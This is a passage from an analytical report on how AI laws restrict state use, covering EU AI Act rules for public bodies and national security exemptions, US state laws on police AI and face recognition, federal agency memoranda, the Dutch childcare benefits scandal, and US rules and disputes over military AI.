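Private operators of older systems get more lenient terms than public bodies, which have until 2030 to comply. Private operators' systems have to comply only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply, so an unchanged system might never have to. Public authorities have to bring their older systems into line by the deadline even if nothing about them changes.

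The Omnibus also clarified that national bodies protecting fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work.

The EU's AI Act places at least as many restrictions on civilian public authorities as on companies, so the claim that AI legislation concentrates on consumer harms rather than state uses does not hold for the Act as written. But the Act gives a benefits claimant little protection in December 2026, because the duties that matter most to claimants do not take effect for another year.

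### Police reports written with AI

No US state has a law on public bodies as broad as the AI Act, but several have restricted particular uses. One of the most specific laws is California's SB 524, which has applied since 1 January 2026 to police reports written with AI. According to *Law enforcement agencies* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the software processes the audio from an officer's body camera and writes a first draft of the report, which the officer then reviews and finalises.

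California's Penal Code section 13663 applies to every state or local agency in California that employs peace officers. According to *SB 524*, a guide by the law firm Aleshire & Wynder, the law covers only software that drafts the narrative of a police report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The text in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* requires each agency to have a policy that makes these reports name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of them. The officer who prepared the report must sign it.

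The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI processed. Vendors may share or use the data only for the agency's purposes or under a court order, although they may also use it to refine the system, according to AGORA's *California SB 524*. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* (2026) shows that the law distinguishes the "first draft", which AI alone produces, from the "official report", which the officer signs. Only the signed version counts as the officer's statement. A defence lawyer can therefore hold the officer to its contents, including any errors the software made.

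SB 524 creates no regulator and sets no fines. Defence lawyers are most likely to enforce it, by asking in court whether a report carries the required statement and which recordings the AI used. One of their groups, the California Public Defenders Association, sponsored the law, according to the California Legislature's *Law enforcement agencies* (2025). According to another analysis by the Legislature, supporters argued that police agencies were testing a program called Draft One while largely keeping its use secret. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges could not know that AI had written the reports they relied on.

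*Bill to Require Law Enforcement Disclosure if AI Was Used* (Symon, 2025) reports that police organisations opposed the bill. The Assembly narrowed the record-keeping rules before passing it by 50 votes to 17. The bill's author, Senator Jesse Arreguín, defended it in his office's statement, *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, on the ground that errors in police reports can deprive people of their freedom. The statement also praised AI for saving officers time, which is consistent with a law that requires police to disclose their use of AI but doesn't ban it.

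### Texas and New York

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect the same day as SB 524, is broader but in some ways weaker. Legislators removed private-sector duties from the early version, including duties to assess high-risk systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. For private companies, the final act mainly bans intentionally harmful conduct, such as building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

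Several rules for public bodies survived. State and local agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Agencies may not use AI to give people a social score that leads to unfair treatment, or to identify individuals without consent from biometric data or images gathered online. The ban on identification applies only if gathering the data would infringe a right the person already has under the constitution or another law, so it may add little to existing protection. The act's definition of a government entity leaves out public universities and hospital districts.

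Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, so people harmed by an agency can't sue under it. An offender has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. The attorney general also normally defends Texas agencies in court, so a suit against a company seems much more likely than one against a state agency.

New York started with strict rules for its agencies and then moved towards disclosure. In December 2024 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the LOADinG Act, a law on automated decision-making by state agencies. As passed, it required meaningful human review when agencies used automated systems in decisions about benefits or people's rights. Agencies also had to test these systems for bias and accuracy.

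Hochul and legislators agreed in early 2025 to amendments that considerably narrowed the law. The current version relies mainly on transparency. Agencies must disclose certain automated tools, and the state's technology office must maintain an inventory of AI systems. Agencies also can't use AI in ways that override workers' rights under collective agreements or displace workers from their jobs. As in California, no separate regulator can fine an agency that breaks the rules. State employees kept clearer protection than benefits claimants, perhaps because public-sector unions could speak for them in the negotiations.

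### Face recognition in the US states

Limits on police face recognition are older than most AI laws. San Francisco banned its agencies from using the technology in 2019, and several states followed with limits.

In Massachusetts, police who want a face recognition search generally need a court order, and they must send the request to the state police, the motor vehicle registry or the FBI. To get the order, they must present specific facts showing that the search is relevant to a criminal investigation. They don't need an order in an emergency or to identify someone who has died. Washington State requires state and local agencies to publish an accountability report before they use the technology, and its police generally need a warrant for live identification or continuous tracking.

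Maine goes further by prohibiting state and local officials from using face surveillance, except for a few purposes such as investigating serious crimes. Courts can't admit evidence that officials obtain in violation of the law, and people harmed by a violation can sue. The law can therefore be enforced without relying on the police or the attorney general. In that respect it is stronger than TRAIGA, although it covers only one technology.

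Legislatures can also loosen these laws. Virginia passed a statute in 2021 that barred local police from using face recognition without explicit legislative approval, then allowed its use again under conditions in 2022.

### Federal civilian agencies

Congress has mostly told the executive branch to write its own rules. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2023, requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses for five years and to publish them where the law allows.

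Both are restrictive, but neither forbids any use of AI or gives people a right to appeal a decision that AI helped to make. The rules that come closest are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, which replaced Biden administration guidance that was only a year old.

M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet its minimum practices. They must test these systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and give people a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system. Under M-25-22, a companion memorandum on purchasing, agencies' contracts must, for example, bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent.

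The first memorandum lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a minimum practice after finding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. Limited pilot projects can also avoid some of the requirements.

The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and the Department of War and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories. It covers federal immigration agencies unless their systems fall under one of these exclusions.

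OMB and the agencies enforce these rules. Someone harmed by an agency's AI may be able to sue under the Constitution, privacy law or administrative law, but usually not under an OMB memorandum. Federal civilian AI fits the claim better than European or state AI does, because the binding law is limited and the detailed requirements are only in an executive rule.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

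A failure in the Netherlands suggests how slowly harm by the state can lead to binding law. For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters. Many had to repay everything they had received, often because of a small error on a form. Some lost their homes or their jobs.

The authority selected the families partly by using a self-learning model that scored benefit applications for risk. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores. The repayment demands came from officials' harsh interpretation of benefits law, not from the model, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until October 2019. A law on algorithms alone would therefore not have prevented the scandal.

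In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for the unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, so general data protection law did apply.

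New rules on algorithms were softer than this reaction might suggest. The government set up a public register of algorithms, but agencies could choose whether to list theirs. In 2022 members of parliament passed a motion, which isn't a law, calling for mandatory human rights assessments before agencies use algorithms to make decisions about people. The data protection authority gained a unit to coordinate oversight of algorithms. The main statute that followed dealt with compensation for the parents.

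The binding restriction came from the EU. The AI Act classes AI used to decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk and requires the office using it to assess the effect on fundamental rights. It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the scandal. The Commission's April 2021 proposal already covered benefits. It came only three months after the cabinet resigned, and officials must have been working on it for much longer. The European Parliament added the rights assessment later, and the scandal is a more plausible influence on that amendment.

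If the Dutch tax authority were using a comparable system today, it might not have to meet these duties until August 2030, more than nine years after the cabinet resigned.

### Victims, local control and courts

The civilian uses that legislatures have restricted tend to harm identifiable people. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect in security footage. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to stop making arrests based solely on face recognition. Defendants whose police reports contain AI errors are also identifiable, as are parents who receive unjustified demands for repayment.

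Legislatures also tend to control the agencies they restrict. California's legislature can write rules for the state's police, call their chiefs to hearings and cut their funding. Even in the EU, national parliaments decide whether their police may use live face recognition under the exceptions to the EU's ban.

Many of the restrictions also depend on courts. Judges approve searches in Massachusetts and at Prague's airport, and they can exclude evidence in Maine. Court review doesn't guarantee protection, since Dutch courts sided with the tax authority against parents for years. But a hearing still gives people a way to find out what an agency did and to challenge it.

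Federal civilian agencies are the exception. Their mistakes have identifiable victims, Congress has authority over them, and courts can hear many cases against them, yet Congress has left most of the detailed rules to OMB. These conditions may make legislatures more likely to restrict state use, but they are clearly not sufficient.

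## How do AI laws exempt national security, and why?

The AI Act sets rules for police, courts and welfare offices, but Article 2(3) exempts defence and national security. Lawmakers elsewhere have written similar clauses. Such a clause reflects a deliberate choice, unlike a law that simply doesn't mention military AI.

### The wording of Article 2(3)

Under Article 2(3) of the current text, as reproduced on the website euaiact.com, the EU AI Act doesn't affect areas outside EU law or member states' powers over national security. The main exemption removes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A final paragraph extends the exemption to some systems that nobody has put on the EU market. For example, if an American firm analyses satellite images on its own servers and only a European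 army uses the results, the Act doesn't apply to the firm's system.

The words "in so far" make the exemption depend on how a system is used, regardless of who owns it. An army's use of AI to find enemy vehicles in drone footage is outside the Act. If the same army uses AI to rank applicants for clerical jobs, the purpose is arguably recruitment, and the Act's rules on hiring could apply.

According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the exemption depends on the purpose or use of a system, not the kind of body using it, and it can cover private firms that carry out security work for a government. This approach is practical because countries organise security work differently (Denmark's domestic intelligence service, for instance, is part of its police), so a single list of exempt agencies would suit some of them badly. The drawback is that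 any public body, including an ordinary police force, can claim the exemption for a particular operation.

"Exclusively" is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it would bring a product under the Act for all its users as soon as it had one civilian customer. The Act's preamble supports a narrower reading. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, though it can't override the articles. The relevant passage, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, deals with four situations:

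- Someone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily. The Act applies to that use, and the user must make sure that the system complies.
- A company sells one system for both security and civilian or police purposes. The Act applies, and the company must comply with it.
- A security agency uses such a dual-use system for security purposes. That use stays outside the Act.
- An army or intelligence service adopts a civilian system for security purposes, with or without changing it. That use is also outside the Act.

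If an army lends its face recognition cameras to the police for a football tournament, the cameras' military origin therefore doesn't exempt the police from the law. The police might even take on the duties of the system's provider, which include testing and documentation. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), these duties may apply to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

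In all four situations, armies and intelligence services have no duties under the Act when they act for security purposes. The word "exclusively" restricts the companies that sell to them and the civilian bodies that borrow from them.

### One face recognition system, three users

Suppose that city police look for a murder suspect in a railway station using software that compares faces on live camera footage with a watchlist. This is law enforcement, so the police need a ground that the Act allows and approval from a judge or an independent authority. From December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply as well. The police can't avoid these rules by calling the search a matter of public security, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security. The European Commission also considers the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border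 agencies, to fall within the Act.

The national intelligence service then uses the same cameras and software to follow a suspected foreign agent through the station. The Commission's guidelines give nearly the same example, an agency gathering intelligence with live face recognition, and place it outside the Act. The Act therefore doesn't require the service to get a judge's approval, assess the effect on fundamental rights or register the system. National law may still require a warrant.

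A private security firm might operate the cameras for both the intelligence service and the police. The exemption covers the firm when it works for the intelligence service, just as it covers the service itself. The Act applies when the firm works for the police, even if the same operator is watching the same screen, because law enforcement includes activities that others carry out on the authorities' behalf. The police force remains legally responsible as long as the firm works under its control.

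The software company remains subject to the Act because it sells for both purposes, so its product must meet the Act's requirements. This may indirectly help the people the intelligence service watches, because someone has at least tested the software's accuracy.

The Act's ban on live face recognition covers only use, while its other bans also cover sale and supply. A company can therefore supply an intelligence service with crowd-scanning software and still comply with every rule for sellers. By contrast, nobody may sell a system in the EU that builds a face database by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, unless the sale is exclusively for an exempt purpose.

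A company might try to avoid the Act by labelling a general product "for national security use only". In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission rejects a similar tactic, where a company rules out high-risk uses in its terms of service but promotes them in its marketing. The draft isn't binding and doesn't interpret Article 2(3), but a regulator would have good reason to treat a false security label the same way.

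Terrorism is the hardest case because it is both a crime that police investigate and a threat to national security. A search for a bomber in the station could therefore count as police work, which needs a judge's approval, or as intelligence work, which needs no approval under the Act. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, which includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, "such as terrorist activities". The Court distinguishes such threats from ordinary risks to public security by their nature, their seriousness and the specific circumstances.

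In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, doubts that the distinction between national security and public security works in practice. Vogiatzoglou explains that a threat to national security must be serious and either present or foreseeable, while a risk to public security is general and permanent. A company building a product cannot know which kind of threat a customer will face. Intelligence services and police also increasingly work together, so the same people may pursue both aims.

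Events in Hungary show why the distinction could matter. In 2025 the country criminalised participation in Pride events and used face recognition against protesters, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. Three rights groups urged the Commission to start legal proceedings for a breach of the AI Act. Hungary hadn't invoked national security, but Tech Policy Press warns that a government easily could. Under the Court's definition that argument should fail, because a peaceful march doesn't threaten to destabilise a state, though a court would probably reach that conclusion long after the march.

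### Exemptions outside the EU

Lawmakers elsewhere have defined the scope of the exemption differently. The table compares the EU's clause with four others. One of the four comes from Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a government bill that lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

| Text | What it leaves out | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The purpose of each use |
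| Council of Europe AI convention | Activities related to protecting national security interests, and all matters of national defence | The purpose, though a country may choose to apply the convention to national security |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developed and used exclusively for national defence or security | The purpose, and designation by presidential decree |
| Canada's bill | Anything under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies | Who controls the system |
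| California's AB 2013 | Generative AI developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal body | The purpose and the customer |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its AI convention, a treaty, has an exemption that looks wider than the EU's because an activity need only be "related to" national security to qualify. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a "blanket exemption".

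That description is a little too strong. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) says activities are exempt only "if and insofar" as they relate to national security. The treaty still covers dual-use systems when they are used for other purposes, and regular police work where national security isn't at stake. Exempt activities must also comply with human rights treaties, so any interference with people's rights must have a legal basis and be necessary and proportionate. That condition adds no new duty, because those treaties already bind the countries. The report is also not an authoritative interpretation, and each government will be the first to judge whether its own activities are exempt.

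The convention's exclusion of national defence has no such qualifications. The drafters took it from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit, so the exclusion is weak evidence of what the negotiators thought about AI in war. The convention won't fill the gap in the AI Act. According to a Commission proposal reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU intends to implement the convention mainly through that Act. The proposal cites the two exemptions side by side.

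South Korea's AI law, sometimes translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect in January 2026. Like EU law, it covers police AI but not defence. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists as "high-impact" AI used for biometric analysis in criminal investigations and for decisions by public bodies, such as who qualifies for a service.

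The Korean exemption applies to AI "developed and used exclusively" for defence or security, according to Chambers' *A New Era for AI*. Read literally, this is narrower than the EU's exemption. If the Korean army adopted a commercial product, the law would still apply because the product wasn't developed exclusively for defence. The EU would exempt that use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes the Korean exemption by use alone, which would bring the two laws closer together. A presidential decree determines which systems qualify, so the executive decides how far the law applies to it.

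*Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the national security exemption among the main disputes over the South Korean law, together with weak penalties and the absence of any banned uses. Because the law bans nothing, its exemption matters less than the European one. It frees intelligence services only from duties lighter than a ban, while the European exemption frees them from a ban on live face recognition.

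Canada's bill instead exempted whatever certain officials controlled. Recruitment software at the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, for example, would have been exempt because the service's director controlled it. This rule is simple to apply because nobody has to establish an operation's purpose, but it exempts far more. The bill also excluded federal government institutions in general, so the complaint that AI legislation concentrates on consumer harms rather than state uses fits it much better than it fits the EU's Act.

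California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. It exempts a system only if the developer built it for national security, military or defence purposes and offers it solely to a federal body. A chatbot that the public can use stays covered even if the Pentagon is also a customer. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models built only for US national security customers, which would probably be exempt. California has no power over the Pentagon, but its legislature gave up the chance to make the Pentagon's suppliers disclose their training data.

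### The treaty argument

The official justification for the EU's exemption begins with the limits of the EU's powers. The EU may act only where its member states have given it authority, and the AI Act rests on its authority over the single market and data protection. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. On this view, Article 2(3) of the AI Act merely repeats a limit the treaty already imposes. For military uses, Recital 24 adds that international law is a more appropriate framework for regulating lethal force.

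The Court of Justice rejected the broadest version of this argument in October 2020. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required telecommunications companies to keep data on everyone's calls and locations. *Privacy International* concerned British powers to make such companies hand over data in bulk to intelligence agencies. Governments argued that EU law didn't apply because the measures protected national security. The Court replied that a national security purpose alone cannot make EU law inapplicable. Because the measures placed duties on private companies, EU privacy rules applied. According to Verfassungsblog, the only measures the Court left outside those rules are ones a state carries out without involving a private party.

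The Court still accepted that EU law allowed a government facing a serious and genuine threat to national security to order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited time. The order had to be subject to effective review by a court or an independent body.

In later cases the Court also refused to broaden the concept of national security. The European Commission cites judgments that it doesn't cover road safety (2021) or the organisation of the courts (2023).

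Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exemption contradicts the 2020 rulings because it covers private companies as well as the state. Governments had already proposed nearly identical wording in 2021 for a planned EU regulation on electronic privacy. The words "regardless of the type of entity" look like a response to the Court.

In 2020, however, governments were trying to escape existing EU rules. In the AI Act, EU legislators limited the reach of their own new law, and they have no general duty to regulate everything they could. The rulings are therefore good evidence that the treaty didn't force the EU to exempt private contractors, but weaker evidence that the exemption is unlawful. If a case reached the Court, the judges might avoid ruling on its lawfulness by reading "national security" and "exclusively" strictly.

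The treaty argument is also stronger for some rules than for others. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties group, points out that the Act's requirements mostly ensure that systems are accurate, robust and secure. Such rules govern a product and leave security policy to each country. A rule about when an intelligence service may scan a crowd comes much closer to directing its operations, so the member states' objection has more force there.

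EU law on buying military equipment shows that a narrower exemption was possible. A 2009 directive governs how public bodies buy arms, and the treaties let a government depart from the rules where its essential security interests require it, but the government must be able to justify each departure. The AI Act could have used the same approach for testing security products.

Other EU law may still apply to some exempt systems. Vogiatzoglou argues that, because of the 2020 rulings, data protection law still applies when an intelligence service's AI relies on personal data that private firms first collected. This would cover many surveillance tools, but data protection law governs how personal data is handled. It does much less to regulate how a system performs, or AI that doesn't use personal data.

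### How governments widened the exemption

The Commission's April 2021 proposal exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed adding national security to the exemption.

ECNL published its objections in 2022, supported by seven other organisations, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. The groups complained that nobody had defined "military purposes". They asked, for example, whether the term covered soldiers' use of face recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission. They also warned that governments could revive banned systems by declaring that the systems served national security.

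Their main example was Pegasus, phone spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. It was nominally a national security tool, but governments allegedly also used it for law enforcement and abused it. The case supports the groups' point that agencies may use a surveillance product for purposes other than the declared one, though it isn't evidence about AI in particular.

The groups' amendment kept defence operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy exempt from the Act. For national security, the groups wanted governments to show that each exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate, and wanted other EU law to keep applying.

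According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, the Council's negotiating position exempted military, defence and national security uses, as a number of member states had wanted. The European Parliament's June 2023 position kept the narrower exemption for military purposes, so the two institutions had to resolve the difference in the final talks.

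*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what governments said in private. It draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of member states' ambassadors and interviews with participants. According to the minutes, France's representative insisted on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden backed France at a later meeting. A source in the Parliament told the reporters that "this battle was one of the toughest and we lost it".

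The minutes are strong evidence of what France wanted, but they don't show that France alone caused the outcome. Slovenia had proposed the wider wording a year earlier, and eight other governments agreed with it. Maggiore and colleagues also connect France's stance to its plans for AI video surveillance at the 2024 Paris Olympics. The connection is plausible but weak, because the French law for the Games barred face recognition.

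Some of their conclusions about the final text go too far. For example, they write that police with national security concerns could now "freely" target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance. The Commission's guidelines and the Court's definition both suggest otherwise, since keeping order at a protest is normally a matter of public security rather than national security. The danger is that a government could claim national security anyway and that nobody outside would learn of it in time to object.

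Governments also sought wider exceptions for police. Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones, and the Act's preamble does exclude prisons and border control areas from the ban on live face recognition. Spain defended AI that predicts crime. The Act still covers police, with a list of conditions. But governments obtained a complete exclusion for national security, probably because they could invoke the treaty for it and not for ordinary policing.

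EU member states have continued to press for police interests since the AI Act passed. At a meeting in December 2025, national delegations stressed that the guidelines on high-risk AI should meet the operational needs of law enforcement, according to a Council of the EU document.

When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it left the wording of the exemption's main clause as it was in 2024. It also banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse, citing the widespread use of such systems since the Act was adopted. This amendment, at least, fits the complaint that AI legislation concentrates on consumer harms rather than state uses.

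### The case for an exemption

Governments have better arguments for an exemption than the treaty alone, including that other law already governs military and intelligence work. The laws of war determine whom soldiers may attack and how much harm to civilians is acceptable. An AI law written largely for employers, lenders and public offices can't settle those questions, and if it included rules on them, commanders might face conflicting requirements. Many European intelligence services also work under their own statutes, with warrants and inspectors cleared to read secret files.

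ECNL and its allies largely accepted this argument for the battlefield. It is less convincing for intelligence work at home in peacetime, where the laws of war don't apply but human rights law and national constitutions do. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer whom Maggiore and colleagues interviewed, expects the exemptions to have little practical impact because those protections remain. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replies that in most cases oversight begins only after a violation. The AI Act's main duties apply before anyone uses a system, so people lose that early protection when a use is exempt.

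AI laws also exempt national security to protect secrets. A public register that listed an intelligence service's systems would help hostile states and terrorists work out how to avoid them. Even confidential inspections are risky, because each additional official who knows about a system could leak its details. An AI regulator used to checking recruitment software might also lack staff with security clearance.

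But the need for secrecy justifies only keeping the information from the public. The Act already keeps police and migration systems in a non-public section of its database. Legislators could have created a similar arrangement for intelligence services, or given the task to the inspectors who already oversee them. Governments can fairly argue that a leak about an intelligence system might get people killed, so fewer people should see that information than see the police register. That would justify a smaller group of inspectors with stricter clearance.

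The argument from operational need is that compliance can take too long. An intelligence service that learns of an attack planned for the same evening can't wait for a rights assessment. Armies at war may have to update their software every few days as an enemy adapts, and a formal compliance process could leave soldiers with outdated tools against opponents who won't follow the AI Act.

Emergency procedures, such as the one that lets police start live face recognition and seek approval afterwards, partly address this argument, and the Court's 2020 rulings allowed exceptional measures against serious threats. But these procedures suit a single search better than a weapon whose software changes every week, so the argument for exemption is stronger for armies in combat than for domestic intelligence services.

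The argument for exempting national security is stronger when the rule requires prior approval than when it requires testing. ECNL warned that excluding security uses could lead agencies to deploy unreliable and insecure AI where mistakes do the most harm. A face recognition system that often picks out the wrong person wastes an intelligence service's time as well as harming the people it misidentifies. The AI Act does not require the service to test such software, though a careful one will do so anyway.

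## What rules cover military AI, and what has Congress proposed?

Even where AI laws exempt national security, soldiers who use AI must obey the laws of war, also called the law of armed conflict. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If software proposes bombing a warehouse, for example, the commander still needs good reason to think the enemy uses it, and must consider who might be inside.

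The law of armed conflict governs the attack, whatever tools the attacker uses, so it sets no accuracy standard for targeting software and no minimum time for an officer to check a recommendation. US military lawyers review new weapons before the forces use them, but they mainly ask whether soldiers could ever use the weapon lawfully. Responsibility stays with people, but Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) warns that it becomes harder to assign when civilian deaths result from a mix of flawed data, wrong outputs and operators' mistakes.

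The law of armed conflict also has no force outside armed conflict. Just Security gives the example of US strikes on boats in the Pacific and the Caribbean, which have killed more than 200 people suspected of smuggling drugs. It argues that human rights law, which permits lethal force much more rarely, governs those strikes. (The Trump administration maintains that the country is in an armed conflict with drug cartels.)

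### Directive 3000.09

The most specific US rules on weapons that choose their own targets are in an executive rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The original text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A drone that a soldier sends to search a valley and destroy any tank it finds is autonomous, while a missile that steers itself towards a tank the soldier has picked out is only semi-autonomous.

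The directive bans neither weapon. Its main rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where to send the drone, for how long and against what targets. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles may involve even less human input, because nobody could approve each shot in time.

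The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has never had a clear definition. The Pentagon has a reason to leave it open, since any fixed rule would suit either the drone or the ship's gun badly, but a standard that adapts to every weapon is also very hard to violate.

The directive's procedure is more demanding than its main rule. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before the military fields it. The 2023 update created a working group to help with these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Some weapons are exempt from the reviews, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also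 waive a review for urgent military need.

Software that recommends targets to people mostly falls outside these reviews. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that uses AI to help officers find and choose targets. The US military has used it since at least 2019, when it contributed to the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to a book cited by Just Security. When an officer approves each target on Maven's list, the officer has at least formally made the selection, so no autonomous weapon is involved.

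That formal selection may not mean much. Israeli officers reportedly often treated recommendations from Lavender, a system that proposed people as targets, as if they were human decisions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommends updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them.

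### What Congress had already enacted

Before 2026, Congress used the NDAA, the annual defence policy law, mainly to keep itself informed about autonomous weapons. The NDAA for 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The NDAA for 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

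The 2025 law also declares that, under US policy, AI should not undermine the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This policy statement sets no test that a system must pass and no penalty. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi also affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement isn't a treaty.

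Reporting duties barely count as restrictive in the sense used here. They may make officials more careful, and they give members of Congress something to ask about, but none of these provisions forbids a weapon or defines "appropriate" judgment. Enacted law on military AI fits the complaint about AI legislation well, because most of the restrictions are in rules that a secretary of defense can rewrite.

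### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Some limits on military AI came from its suppliers. AI developers set conditions on how customers may use their models, and these conditions can become part of a government contract. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". The Arms Control Association took the order as a sign that the Pentagon would also reconsider its own earlier restraints.

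Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts, and Congress created it to guard against sabotage by hostile powers. The Arms Control Association called the Pentagon's measures against a prominent American technology firm unprecedented.

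The Pentagon's side has a serious democratic argument, since voters can remove the politicians who direct the armed forces but have no similar power over a software company. Commanders also can't plan operations around a tool that its supplier might withdraw halfway through. And "lawful" is a real limit, since the law of armed conflict and the Constitution still apply.

The argument for the company's position is that Congress has enacted few limits on military AI, so "any lawful use" allows most uses, and a contract may be the only firm limit. But contracts are a weak safeguard because the public rarely sees them, people harmed by a breach usually can't enforce them, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

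### The June memorandum

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, extended much of the Pentagon's position to every US security agency. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system their missions depend on. Companies also can't make significant changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

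As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. This also applies to subcontractors. The text published by the White House lets agency heads grant exceptions of up to a year if national security requires them. They must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

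The memorandum also includes limits on the agencies themselves. It holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties and requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses its civil liberties assurances as lip service. That is a little harsh, because the memorandum also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems. The policy should resemble the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, but the executive would write it too.

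For weapons, the memorandum's most important instruction was to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum gives little indication of what the update should contain. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, which could support either stricter or looser reviews.

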